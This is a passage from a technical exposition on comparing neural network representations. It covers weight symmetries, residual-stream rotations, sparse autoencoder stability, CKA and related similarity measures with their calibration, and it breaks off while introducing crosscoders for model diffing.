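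Some nonlinear functions allow more than reordering. For a ReLU neuron, φ(sz) = sφ(z) for any positive s, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's output unchanged. GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, which allows only reordering, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025).

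Fine-tuning can add another arbitrary choice of coordinates. The popular method LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding the product BA of two thin matrices. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses how replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA gives the same product for any invertible G. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have identical weight matrices even though their A matrices look unrelated.

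The most important freedom for comparing language models concerns the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers for each word. Every block reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the transformer computes. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors and satisfies QᵀQ = I. Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_inQᵀ, and every matrix W_out that writes to it with QW_out. Wherever the original network had x in its stream, the new one has Qx, and each block reads

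(W_inQᵀ)(Qx) = W_in x

The neurons inside the block therefore receive the same input as before. The block's output is already rotated when it is added to the stream, so it matches what is there. The matrix that produces the final scores then undoes the rotation.

The proof must also handle the normalisation step before each block, which keeps the activations at a steady scale. The simplest kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a multiple of its length. Rotation does not change lengths, so normalising and rotating give the same result in either order. Most versions also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which would make the order matter, but one can first fold the scales into the next matrix that reads from the stream.

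LayerNorm, which is older than RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, so an arbitrary rotation changes the result. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm. In some models, most rotations still change the outputs. These models also normalise each block's output and multiply it by learned scales before adding it to the stream. The normalisation comes between W_out and the scales, so the scales cannot be folded into W_out.

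Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, randomly rotated the residual stream of a trained 200-million-parameter model with a suitable normalisation. The loss barely moved from about 3.02, changing far less than it did with a new random seed. Yet if the original and rotated models' residual streams had been compared coordinate by coordinate, they would have appeared to have almost nothing in common.

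### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. In the first network, the first coordinate equals 2 if a text contains a confession and 0 if not, and the second is set the same way for apologies. The second network has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees, which turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Text | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
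| Confession only | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Apology only | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| Both | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A researcher who compares the coordinates one at a time finds a perfect confession detector in the first network and apparently none in the second. The second network's first coordinate is 0 for texts with both a confession and an apology and for texts with neither, and its second coordinate has the same value for a lone confession as for a lone apology. The first network's confession coordinate has a correlation of only 0.71 with each of the second network's coordinates.

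The distances between texts are the same in both networks. The text with only a confession and the text with only an apology are 2.83 apart, and each is 2 away from the text with both. The second network also keeps all the information about confessions, because multiplying the sum of its two coordinates by 0.71 recovers the values 2, 0, 2 and 0.

How different the networks are therefore depends on which changes of coordinates the researcher chooses to ignore. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, make this choice explicit. Put each network's activations in a matrix, X or Y, with one row per text. The distance between the networks is then

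min ‖X − YT‖

where T ranges over the transformations to ignore, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If T can only reorder coordinates, the distance in the example is 3.06, which is large given that X itself has size 4. If T can be any rotation, the distance is 0.

A measure that ignores rotations can miss a difference that matters. Suppose the next step in both networks is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first network has no negative numbers, so nothing changes. In the second, the lone apology moves from (−1.41, 1.41) to (0, 1.41), and its distance from the lone confession falls from 2.83 to 1.41. Just before the ReLU, the measure would have rated the two networks identical.

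*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows the same problem in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many neurons in AlexNet's first layer detect edges at particular angles. Randomly rotating the layer leaves almost no recognisable edge detectors, yet the common similarity measures treat the two versions as equivalent.

### When the axes are special

Researchers call a basis *privileged* if the architecture or the training gives its axes a special role. The hidden neurons of a feed-forward block have a privileged basis because φ acts on each one separately. Two networks could still learn different neurons, so Khosla and Williams tested whether they learn similar ones. They trained image classifiers with different seeds, matched the neurons of one network with those of another, and gradually rotated one representation. The match got steadily worse as the rotation increased, in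 both early and late layers. The same happened with networks that had different architectures or were trained on different image sets. The axes therefore match better than chance, though far from perfectly.

The residual stream's axes stand out in practice, though they should mean nothing, since the stream has no such function acting on single coordinates and can be rotated freely. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, each would be spread over all the coordinates, and the values would follow a normal distribution. They checked this with the kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which is 3 for a normal distribution. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

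They ruled out two possible causes. Removing LayerNorm's dependence on the axes left the extreme values in place, and models trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, which makes rounding errors an unlikely explanation. The main remaining suspect was Adam, the optimiser that most developers use. Plain gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient. Adam instead moves each weight i by

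−η mᵢ/√vᵢ

where mᵢ is a running average of that weight's gradient and vᵢ a running average of its square. On the first step each ratio is 1 or −1, whatever the size of the gradient. Leaving aside the minus sign, a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step of (η, η). If one first rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees, takes the step and rotates back, the step is (1.41η, 0). The result depends on the axes, whereas plain gradient descent gives the same step either way. As *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* puts the consequence, rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards would yield the same model with gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

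Elhage and colleagues suggested that Adam was responsible for the extreme values, but did not claim to have proved it. Later experiments support them: the extreme values disappear with a version of Adam that stores its gradients in a rotated basis. For LoRA, Li and colleagues prove that, of the coordinate changes that leave the product BA unchanged, Adam respects only reorderings and sign changes.

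If the optimiser is the cause, the special axes should emerge during training. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests this on pairs of Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, that differ in seed and data order. It measures how much better the coordinates of two models match in their own bases than after a random rotation. At the start of training, this advantage averaged 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, and the advantage kept growing until the last checkpoint. Comparing coordinates across seeds may therefore work better for fully trained models than for models stopped early.

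### Matching neurons across seeds

Even where the axes are special, their order is arbitrary, so researchers have to match neurons before comparing them. The survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024) describes two common ways to do this. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs, and weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights. With either method, the Hungarian algorithm can find the best one-to-one pairing within a layer without trying every possibility.

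The largest test of individual neurons in language models found few good matches. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds on 100 million tokens (words or word pieces). For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. From this they subtracted a baseline, the highest correlation after the other model's neurons were randomly mixed, in effect by a rotation. They averaged the differences across the other models and called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5. By this measure, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) were universal in the medium-sized GPT-2, compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in a Pythia model.

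Matching each neuron to its best partner can be misleading, because a very wide network contains a close match for almost any neuron. Khosla and Williams give an example in which two networks with nothing in common both match a third one perfectly. The rotated baseline largely corrects for this, because the mixed neurons provide just as many potential partners. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that they are small.

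Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, such as responding to medical texts or to a comma just before the current word. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that these neurons also tend to persist from one stage of training to the next, especially in deeper layers. But more than 95% of neurons lack a close counterpart even in a model trained on the same data. So if a neuron in one model has no match in another trained on different data, the difference in data is not needed to explain the mismatch.

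### Why subtraction usually works after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of its base, so neuron 512 is initially the same neuron in both. Researchers rely on this correspondence when they subtract one model's activations from the other's and interpret the result as the effect of fine-tuning.

In theory, the axes should stay in place during training. Rotating the whole residual stream does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Swapping two neurons would require large, coordinated weight changes without lowering the loss. Experiments also suggest that neurons keep their identities during a run. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that the reordering that matches two fully trained networks also matches their earlier checkpoints.

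In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations. Chopra fine-tuned copies of a small Gemma model on four tasks, with up to 2,000 examples each. The model had already been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Chopra compared the activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the three layers tested, the similarity never fell below 0.96. The 45-degree rotation in the example above reduced it to 0.71.

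Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart. If they have the same length, their difference is 28% as long as either of them, which leaves room for substantial changes. Chopra also passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and compared the latents. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity at layer 22 was 0.960 for activations but only 0.557 for latents. Both numbers describe the same change in the same model, and neither is the true amount of change. A few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine between activations and hide changes in the others, while a latent that switches on at a threshold can turn a small shift into a large one.

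Dictionaries trained on base models mostly continue to work after fine-tuning, which is further evidence that the coordinates survive. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that base-model dictionaries reconstruct the activations of instruction-tuned models almost as well as dictionaries trained on those models, judged by the effect on next-word prediction. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), however, a dictionary from the base model worked equally well at five of the six depths tested but not at the deepest. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a base model's dictionary rebuilt the direction behind a chat model's refusals with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for a dictionary further trained on chat data. The old coordinates may be least accurate for the features that fine-tuning changes most.

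The theoretical argument is not a guarantee either, because Adam does not follow the gradient exactly, and individual features can turn even if the stream as a whole does not. Drift also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moved hidden states further from the base model than a variant designed to limit such movement. Researchers can check a particular pair by finding the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. If little rotation is needed, subtraction is reasonable. Separately trained models need this kind of alignment before any subtraction, as *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) explains.

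### Sparse autoencoders as a learned basis

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so their axes are poor units for interpretation even where they are special. A sparse autoencoder learns new ones. It turns an activation vector h into latents z and back again:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets most latents to 0. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while only a few latents are active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The dictionary has many more directions than h has dimensions, so it is not strictly a basis, but researchers use it like one.

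If the residual stream rotates, a dictionary that rotates with it has the same latents and the same reconstruction error, so the original axes no longer matter. But many different sums of dictionary directions can produce the same activation vector, and dictionary training can end in any of several good solutions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much this matters by training pairs of dictionaries on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They matched the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the rows of W_enc and once using the columns of W_dec, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared.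 For 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and with nine seeds about 35% of latents still appeared in only one dictionary.

Some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automated test. Its closest counterpart in the other dictionary was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. A single dictionary therefore misses features that another would have found in the same model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

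How much is missing depends on the kind of dictionary and how it was trained. The fraction shared fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older type that penalises the total size of the latents than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of them active. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found almost no unstable latents in the older type, but that type captured 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary with a similar number of active latents.

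### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent, they counted how many of the other dictionaries had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

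The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. If a comparison of two models relies on one unstable latent, that latent probably has little influence.

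A latent can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network learned. In dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents nearly disappeared, but many latents still scored well on an automated test of interpretability.

The individual unstable latents rarely recurred, but the subspace they spanned did. A subspace is the set of all points one can reach by combining certain directions, such as the plane spanned by two directions. The main directions of one dictionary's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents of other dictionaries nearly as well as for that dictionary's own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries often divide up the same region in different ways.

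They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to produce the pattern, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

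The two-dimensional example shows how this affects causal claims. Suppose one dictionary has latents along the confession and apology axes, while a second dictionary for the same model has latents along the diagonals. Only the first has a confession latent. Removing the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from (2, 0), a confession with no apology, leaves (1, −1), so half of the confession signal remains. Removing the whole plane leaves (0, 0) with either dictionary.

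This holds in general. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span a subspace, removing the subspace from h gives h − UUᵀh. Any other such set of directions for the same subspace has the form UR for some rotation R, and

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ

The intervention is therefore the same whichever directions the dictionary learned. A claim that confessions depend on a certain subspace can hold across seeds even if a claim about a single latent does not. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. Individual dictionary directions matched poorly across seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of how localised the causal effects were was stable across separately trained networks.

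The subspace claim is also weaker, especially when the subspace is large. The unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' study effectively filled about 60% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream. A random direction would have roughly 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large, so finding the confession direction there would mean little, and removing the whole subspace would damage much else in the model. A convincing test would use a subspace of a few dimensions and show that removing it reduces admissions more than removing a random subspace of the same size with activations of similar strength.

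To test the training claim, the developer could train several dictionaries on each model with different seeds. If the confession latent appears in most of the fine-tuned model's dictionaries and in none of the base model's, the seed of a single dictionary is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. If it appears in only one of the fine-tuned model's dictionaries, the dialogues aren't needed to explain why the base model's dictionary lacks it.

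## Scores of representational similarity and what they measure

Rotating a representation changes its coordinates but not the distances between inputs. Researchers can therefore compare how two networks arrange the same inputs without matching neurons or latents. This usually gives one number for each pair of layers. Researchers use these numbers to draw conclusions about which layers fine-tuning changed, whether two architectures learn the same things, and whether large models are converging. How far those conclusions hold depends on which differences the formula ignores, how heavily it weights the rest, and which inputs the researchers used.

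### Four measures

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which has become a standard choice. Put one network's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network to get Y. The matrix XXᵀ then holds a number for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their activations, which is large if both inputs depart from the average in the same direction. Linear CKA measures how well this table of pairs agrees with the corresponding table for Y:

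CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. The layers can have different numbers of neurons.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of these correlations. The *Procrustes distance* is the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. For each input, *mutual nearest neighbours* lists the k closest inputs in each network, and the score is the average fraction that the two lists share.

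| Measure | Ignores rotations | Ignores rescaling everything equally | Ignores rescaling features separately | Ignores any change that keeps each input's nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if both representations are first scaled to the same size | No | No |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

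CCA gives the same score when either representation is changed by an invertible linear map. The next layer can undo any such map by adjusting its weights, but Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons not to ignore all of these maps. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can generally turn any representation of those inputs into any other, so a measure that ignores all such maps gives every pair the same score. Second, how much a representation varies along each direction carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions of largest variation, and CCA discards that agreement. Measures that take the amount of variation into account have a drawback of their own.

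### Why the largest directions dominate

Suppose that a layer has 100 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1. A second network has exactly the same features, except that one of them is 10 times larger. Dividing all the matrices by the number of inputs, which does not affect CKA, XᵀX is the identity matrix, with a norm of √100 = 10. YᵀX has 10 in one place on its diagonal and 1 in the other 99, so its squared norm is 100 + 99 = 199. YᵀY has one diagonal entry of 100 and 99 entries of 1, so its norm is √10,099, or about 100.5. Therefore

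CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.20

The next layer of the second network can undo the change exactly by dividing its weights on that feature by 10. The two networks can then compute the same function from the same information in the same way. Their canonical correlations are all 1, but their CKA is 0.20.

The same arithmetic can produce a high score for networks that share very little. Suppose both networks have the enlarged feature, but the other 99 features in the first network are unrelated to the other 99 in the second. With enough inputs to make chance correlations negligible, CKA is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.99.

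Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that this happens in a real network. They took the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary, starting with those along which the activations varied least. For each similarity measure, they compared the distance between the altered layer and the original with the average distance between BERT models trained with different seeds. The CKA distance exceeded that average only after 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier that read the sentiment of film reviews from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, with 50% expected from guessing. The Procrustes distance exceeded its average after about 85% of the components had been deleted,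 when accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA did so after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

That version of CCA failed in the opposite way. In pairs of BERT models that differed only in their seed, layer 7 of one model scored as further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA did better, distinguishing the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Ding and colleagues suggest that seeds mostly add noise to small, unimportant directions, which get too much weight in CCA and almost none in CKA.

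### Moving the score without moving the answers

If CKA depends mostly on the directions of largest variation, then adding such a direction can control the score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They considered a copy of a representation in which some of the points are moved the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the gap between the moved points and the rest becomes the largest source of variation in the copy, and CKA between the copy and the original approaches a limit that is usually low. Moving a single point is enough, but it has to move a long way.

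Researchers tested CKA on the last hidden layer of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the representations of one class of images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations fell towards 0, yet a single linear classifier could still label the images in both versions with more than 90% accuracy.

They then altered a whole network by training an already trained classifier further, to keep its outputs the same while making the CKA values between all pairs of layers match a chosen pattern. They could make all the layers look similar to one another, or all look dissimilar, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.4% at worst. They could also make the chart of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with a similarly small loss of accuracy. In a network altered to have similar layers, they found that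 the training had pushed part of one class away from everything else, although its goals did not specify how to change the CKA values.

Like Braun and colleagues' elephants, these networks are artificial, since ordinary training does not optimize a network to produce a picture of a Christmas tree. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to discredit CKA and that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. But they point to a naturally occurring case, in which other researchers traced the high similarity among the later layers of large networks to a few dominant images. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it often is for published models.

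### Testing the measures against known differences

A fairer test is whether the scores track known differences between networks. Ding and colleagues tested this with 100 BERT models, all fine-tuned from the same base model on the same data with different seeds. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but on sentences designed to defeat a common shortcut their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Using only ordinary sentences, they computed each model's distance from the most accurate one and compared it with the gap in accuracy on the trick sentences. The rank correlation was 0.57 for weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. So some of CCA's sensitivity to seeds, which had looked like a flaw, reflected real differences in behaviour.

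The result did not generalize well. When the seed of the original training also varied, no measure's rank correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.25 on a test involving antonyms or 0.13 on one involving numbers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that little research had examined the link between similar representations and similar function.

The largest comparison of similarity measures so far is the *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which covers 24 measures and 14 architectures for images, language and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether similarity scores track differences in the models' accuracy or individual predictions. Another checks whether neighbouring layers score as more similar than distant ones. The other three use groups of models deliberately trained in different ways and check whether models score as more similar within a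 group than between groups. No measure did best everywhere, and across all tests CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

One of these tests comes close to testing a claim about training. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to each training example. The clue always matched the correct label for one group of models, was random for another, and was correct some of the time for the rest. The groups should therefore have learned to rely on it to different degrees. For one image classifier, CKA separated the groups perfectly, with a score of 1.00. For BERT on film reviews, it scored only 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures reached 0.64. A researcher who relied on CKA for BERT could have concluded that the clue made little difference to the models' representations. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but they note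 that they cannot fully control what a model learns. The tests also cover only the last hidden layer.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Davari and colleagues also found that the early layers of their classifier had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and of a network trained on random labels, even though the three had very different filters. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, suggest that the structure of the inputs confounds the comparison. Two photographs of a blue sky are similar before any network processes them, and an early layer will usually give them similar activations whatever its weights are. The tables of pairwise similarities that CKA compares therefore agree partly because both networks received the same photographs.

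They correct for this by removing from each table the part that the inputs predict. If K₀ is the table of dot products between the raw inputs and K is the table for a layer, they choose the number α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible, then use what is left in place of K. They tested this on two scrambled networks, each made by adding heavy random noise to every weight of a trained image classifier. The first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained classifier and a fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair 0.72. The test used only 20 photographs, a sample small enough to inflate CKA by itself.

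The correction matters most when the inputs change along with the models. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual language model on one task in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and compared each version with the base model on text in the corresponding language. The base model's training data included more English than any other language, so fine-tuning in English should change it least. The plain CKA scores slightly contradicted this expectation, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between CKA and the similarity of each language's texts to the English ones. With the correction, the correlation was 0.72. If the researchers had relied on the plain scores, they would have mistaken a property of the Russian texts for an effect of training on them. For networks compared on a single dataset, Cui and colleagues expect plain and corrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions.

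### Similarity by chance

CKA can also be high when the networks, and even their inputs, have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that X and Y contain independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, for n inputs and d dimensions each. Each feature in X has a true correlation of zero with each feature in Y, but in a sample of n inputs the squared correlation averages about 1/n. There are d² such pairs of features, so after scaling by n the numerator of CKA is about d²/n. In the denominator, each network's features have d variances of about 1 and roughly d² chance correlations with one another, which gives d + d²/n. Hence

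CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

Two unrelated 1,000-dimensional representations have a CKA of about 0.5 when compared on 1,000 inputs. With 4,000 dimensions and the same number of inputs, their CKA is 0.8. At 1,000 dimensions, about 100,000 inputs are needed to bring the score down to 0.01.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive this baseline in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and show why it undermines comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models have wider layers, which raise their scores on a fixed set of inputs even if the models are no more similar. This also happens when the representations are related. If they share only a weak signal and the number of inputs stays fixed, their CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Width affects the mutual nearest-neighbour score much less, because with n inputs, two random lists of k neighbours share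 a fraction k/(n − 1) on average, whatever the width. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

Depth inflates the scores too. Researchers seldom know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs that could score high by chance, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of pairs, and deeper models are usually wider as well.

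Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling. They keep X as it is and put the rows of Y in random order, so that the activations for one input now sit opposite those for another. Each representation keeps its own shape, but any relationship between the two is gone. They recompute the score for a few hundred shuffles and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

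max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score. A CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.51 becomes 0.18, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

If a researcher reports the maximum score over layer pairs, the shuffled scores must be maxima too. For each shuffled score, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, because the maximum still favours pairs that score high by chance. In simulations with unrelated representations, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and depth tested, and the method still detected real relationships when the simulations included them.

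### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The correction changes the evidence for a prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks become more alike as they grow, even if one processes images and the other text, because they are converging on a common statistical model of reality. Their evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with image models.

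Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,024 images with accompanying text, using 204 pairs of models drawn from three families of language models and five families of image models. The widest layers had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. As in the original work, they took the highest score over all layers. They then compared each measure's correlation with language-model capability before and after calibration.

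| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend largely disappears for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but the calibrated CKA values show no systematic rise with model size. The trend is unchanged for measures that compare nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models.

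The networks increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about how close. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, and so depends on exact distances, showed no more agreement than chance for most pairs of models. The increase in agreement about neighbours was clearest for the 10 nearest and flattened for the 100 nearest. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim that the evidence still supports the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

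All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, which is evidence that the models do have some overall similarity. Calibration removed the evidence that this similarity increases with scale.

Shuffling tests only whether any relationship exists, and two networks can pass that test just because both preserve the structure of their inputs. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stays at zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were random noise, which lacks the strong similarities found among photographs. Cui and colleagues' correction addresses a different question and may still be needed when comparing two image models. The shuffles must also keep any groups in the data intact. If the inputs include ten frames from each of a hundred videos, swapping individual frames breaks up the groups and makes the threshold too low.

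### What a score can support

A similarity score describes an association between two sets of activations on a chosen set of inputs. Researchers differ in how much more they infer from it. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) takes high CKA between late layers to mean that they preserve a similar geometry, but states that this does not make one layer a copy of another. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget parts of their training, calls CKA a reliable measure of "representation equivalence". That is right when CKA is exactly 1, because the two representations of those inputs then differ only by a rotation and a change of overall size. A CKA close to 1 does not guarantee that they are nearly equivalent for practical purposes.

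Suppose the base model in the running example has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and fine-tuning on the dialogues leaves them unchanged and adds one more like them, the confession feature. CKA between the two models is 100/(10 × √101), or 0.995. A researcher would probably report that fine-tuning had barely changed the layer, although the new feature might account for every additional admission. If the test inputs contained no confessions, the feature would never vary and CKA would be exactly 1.

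A low score also doesn't show whether two networks use the same mechanism. The enlarged feature lowered CKA to 0.20, even though the network could compute the same thing in the same way. Even networks with identical representations may use different mechanisms, because their later layers may use those representations differently. Braun and colleagues' networks, for example, had the same hidden layer but different outputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can differ considerably from similarity measured by stitching, which tests whether one network can use another's activations. It also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning on their own.

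The scores are useful for deciding which layers to study. A developer may want to know which of 40 layers the confession dialogues changed most. Running careful interventions on every layer is impractical, but calibrated scores for each layer, on conversations with and without mistakes, take seconds to compute. To judge whether a drop in similarity is large, the developer can compare it with the drop for the control model trained without confessions and with the variation between fine-tuning seeds. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, which helps here because CKA and CCA tend to miss different things. Using 100 BERT models, Ding and colleagues found that such screening can even hint at behavioural differences that the test inputs do not reveal.

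A layer whose similarity score stands out is a candidate for closer study, but any claim about mechanism still requires an intervention. The other layers are hard to rule out, since one of them could contain a new feature even with a CKA of 0.995.

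## Features found in only one of two networks

To find out which concepts changed, researchers have to compare individual features rather than whole layers. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and looking for latents without a counterpart is unreliable, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ in many of their latents. A crosscoder avoids the need to match latents by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic. They reported "significant signs of life" in comparing models, but also many features that they did not understand.

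### How a crosscoder labels a feature

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records one layer's activations in each, h in the base model and h′ in the fine-tuned model. From this pair the crosscoder computes a single activity for each latent j:

f_j = ReLU(e_j·h + e′_j·h′ + b_j)

Here e_j and e′_j are learned lists of weights and b_j is a learned constant. Each latent also has two directions, d_j for the base model and d′_j for the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder uses the same activities to reconstruct both models' activations:

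ĥ = Σ_j f_j d_j + c and ĥ′ = Σ_j f_j d′_j + c′

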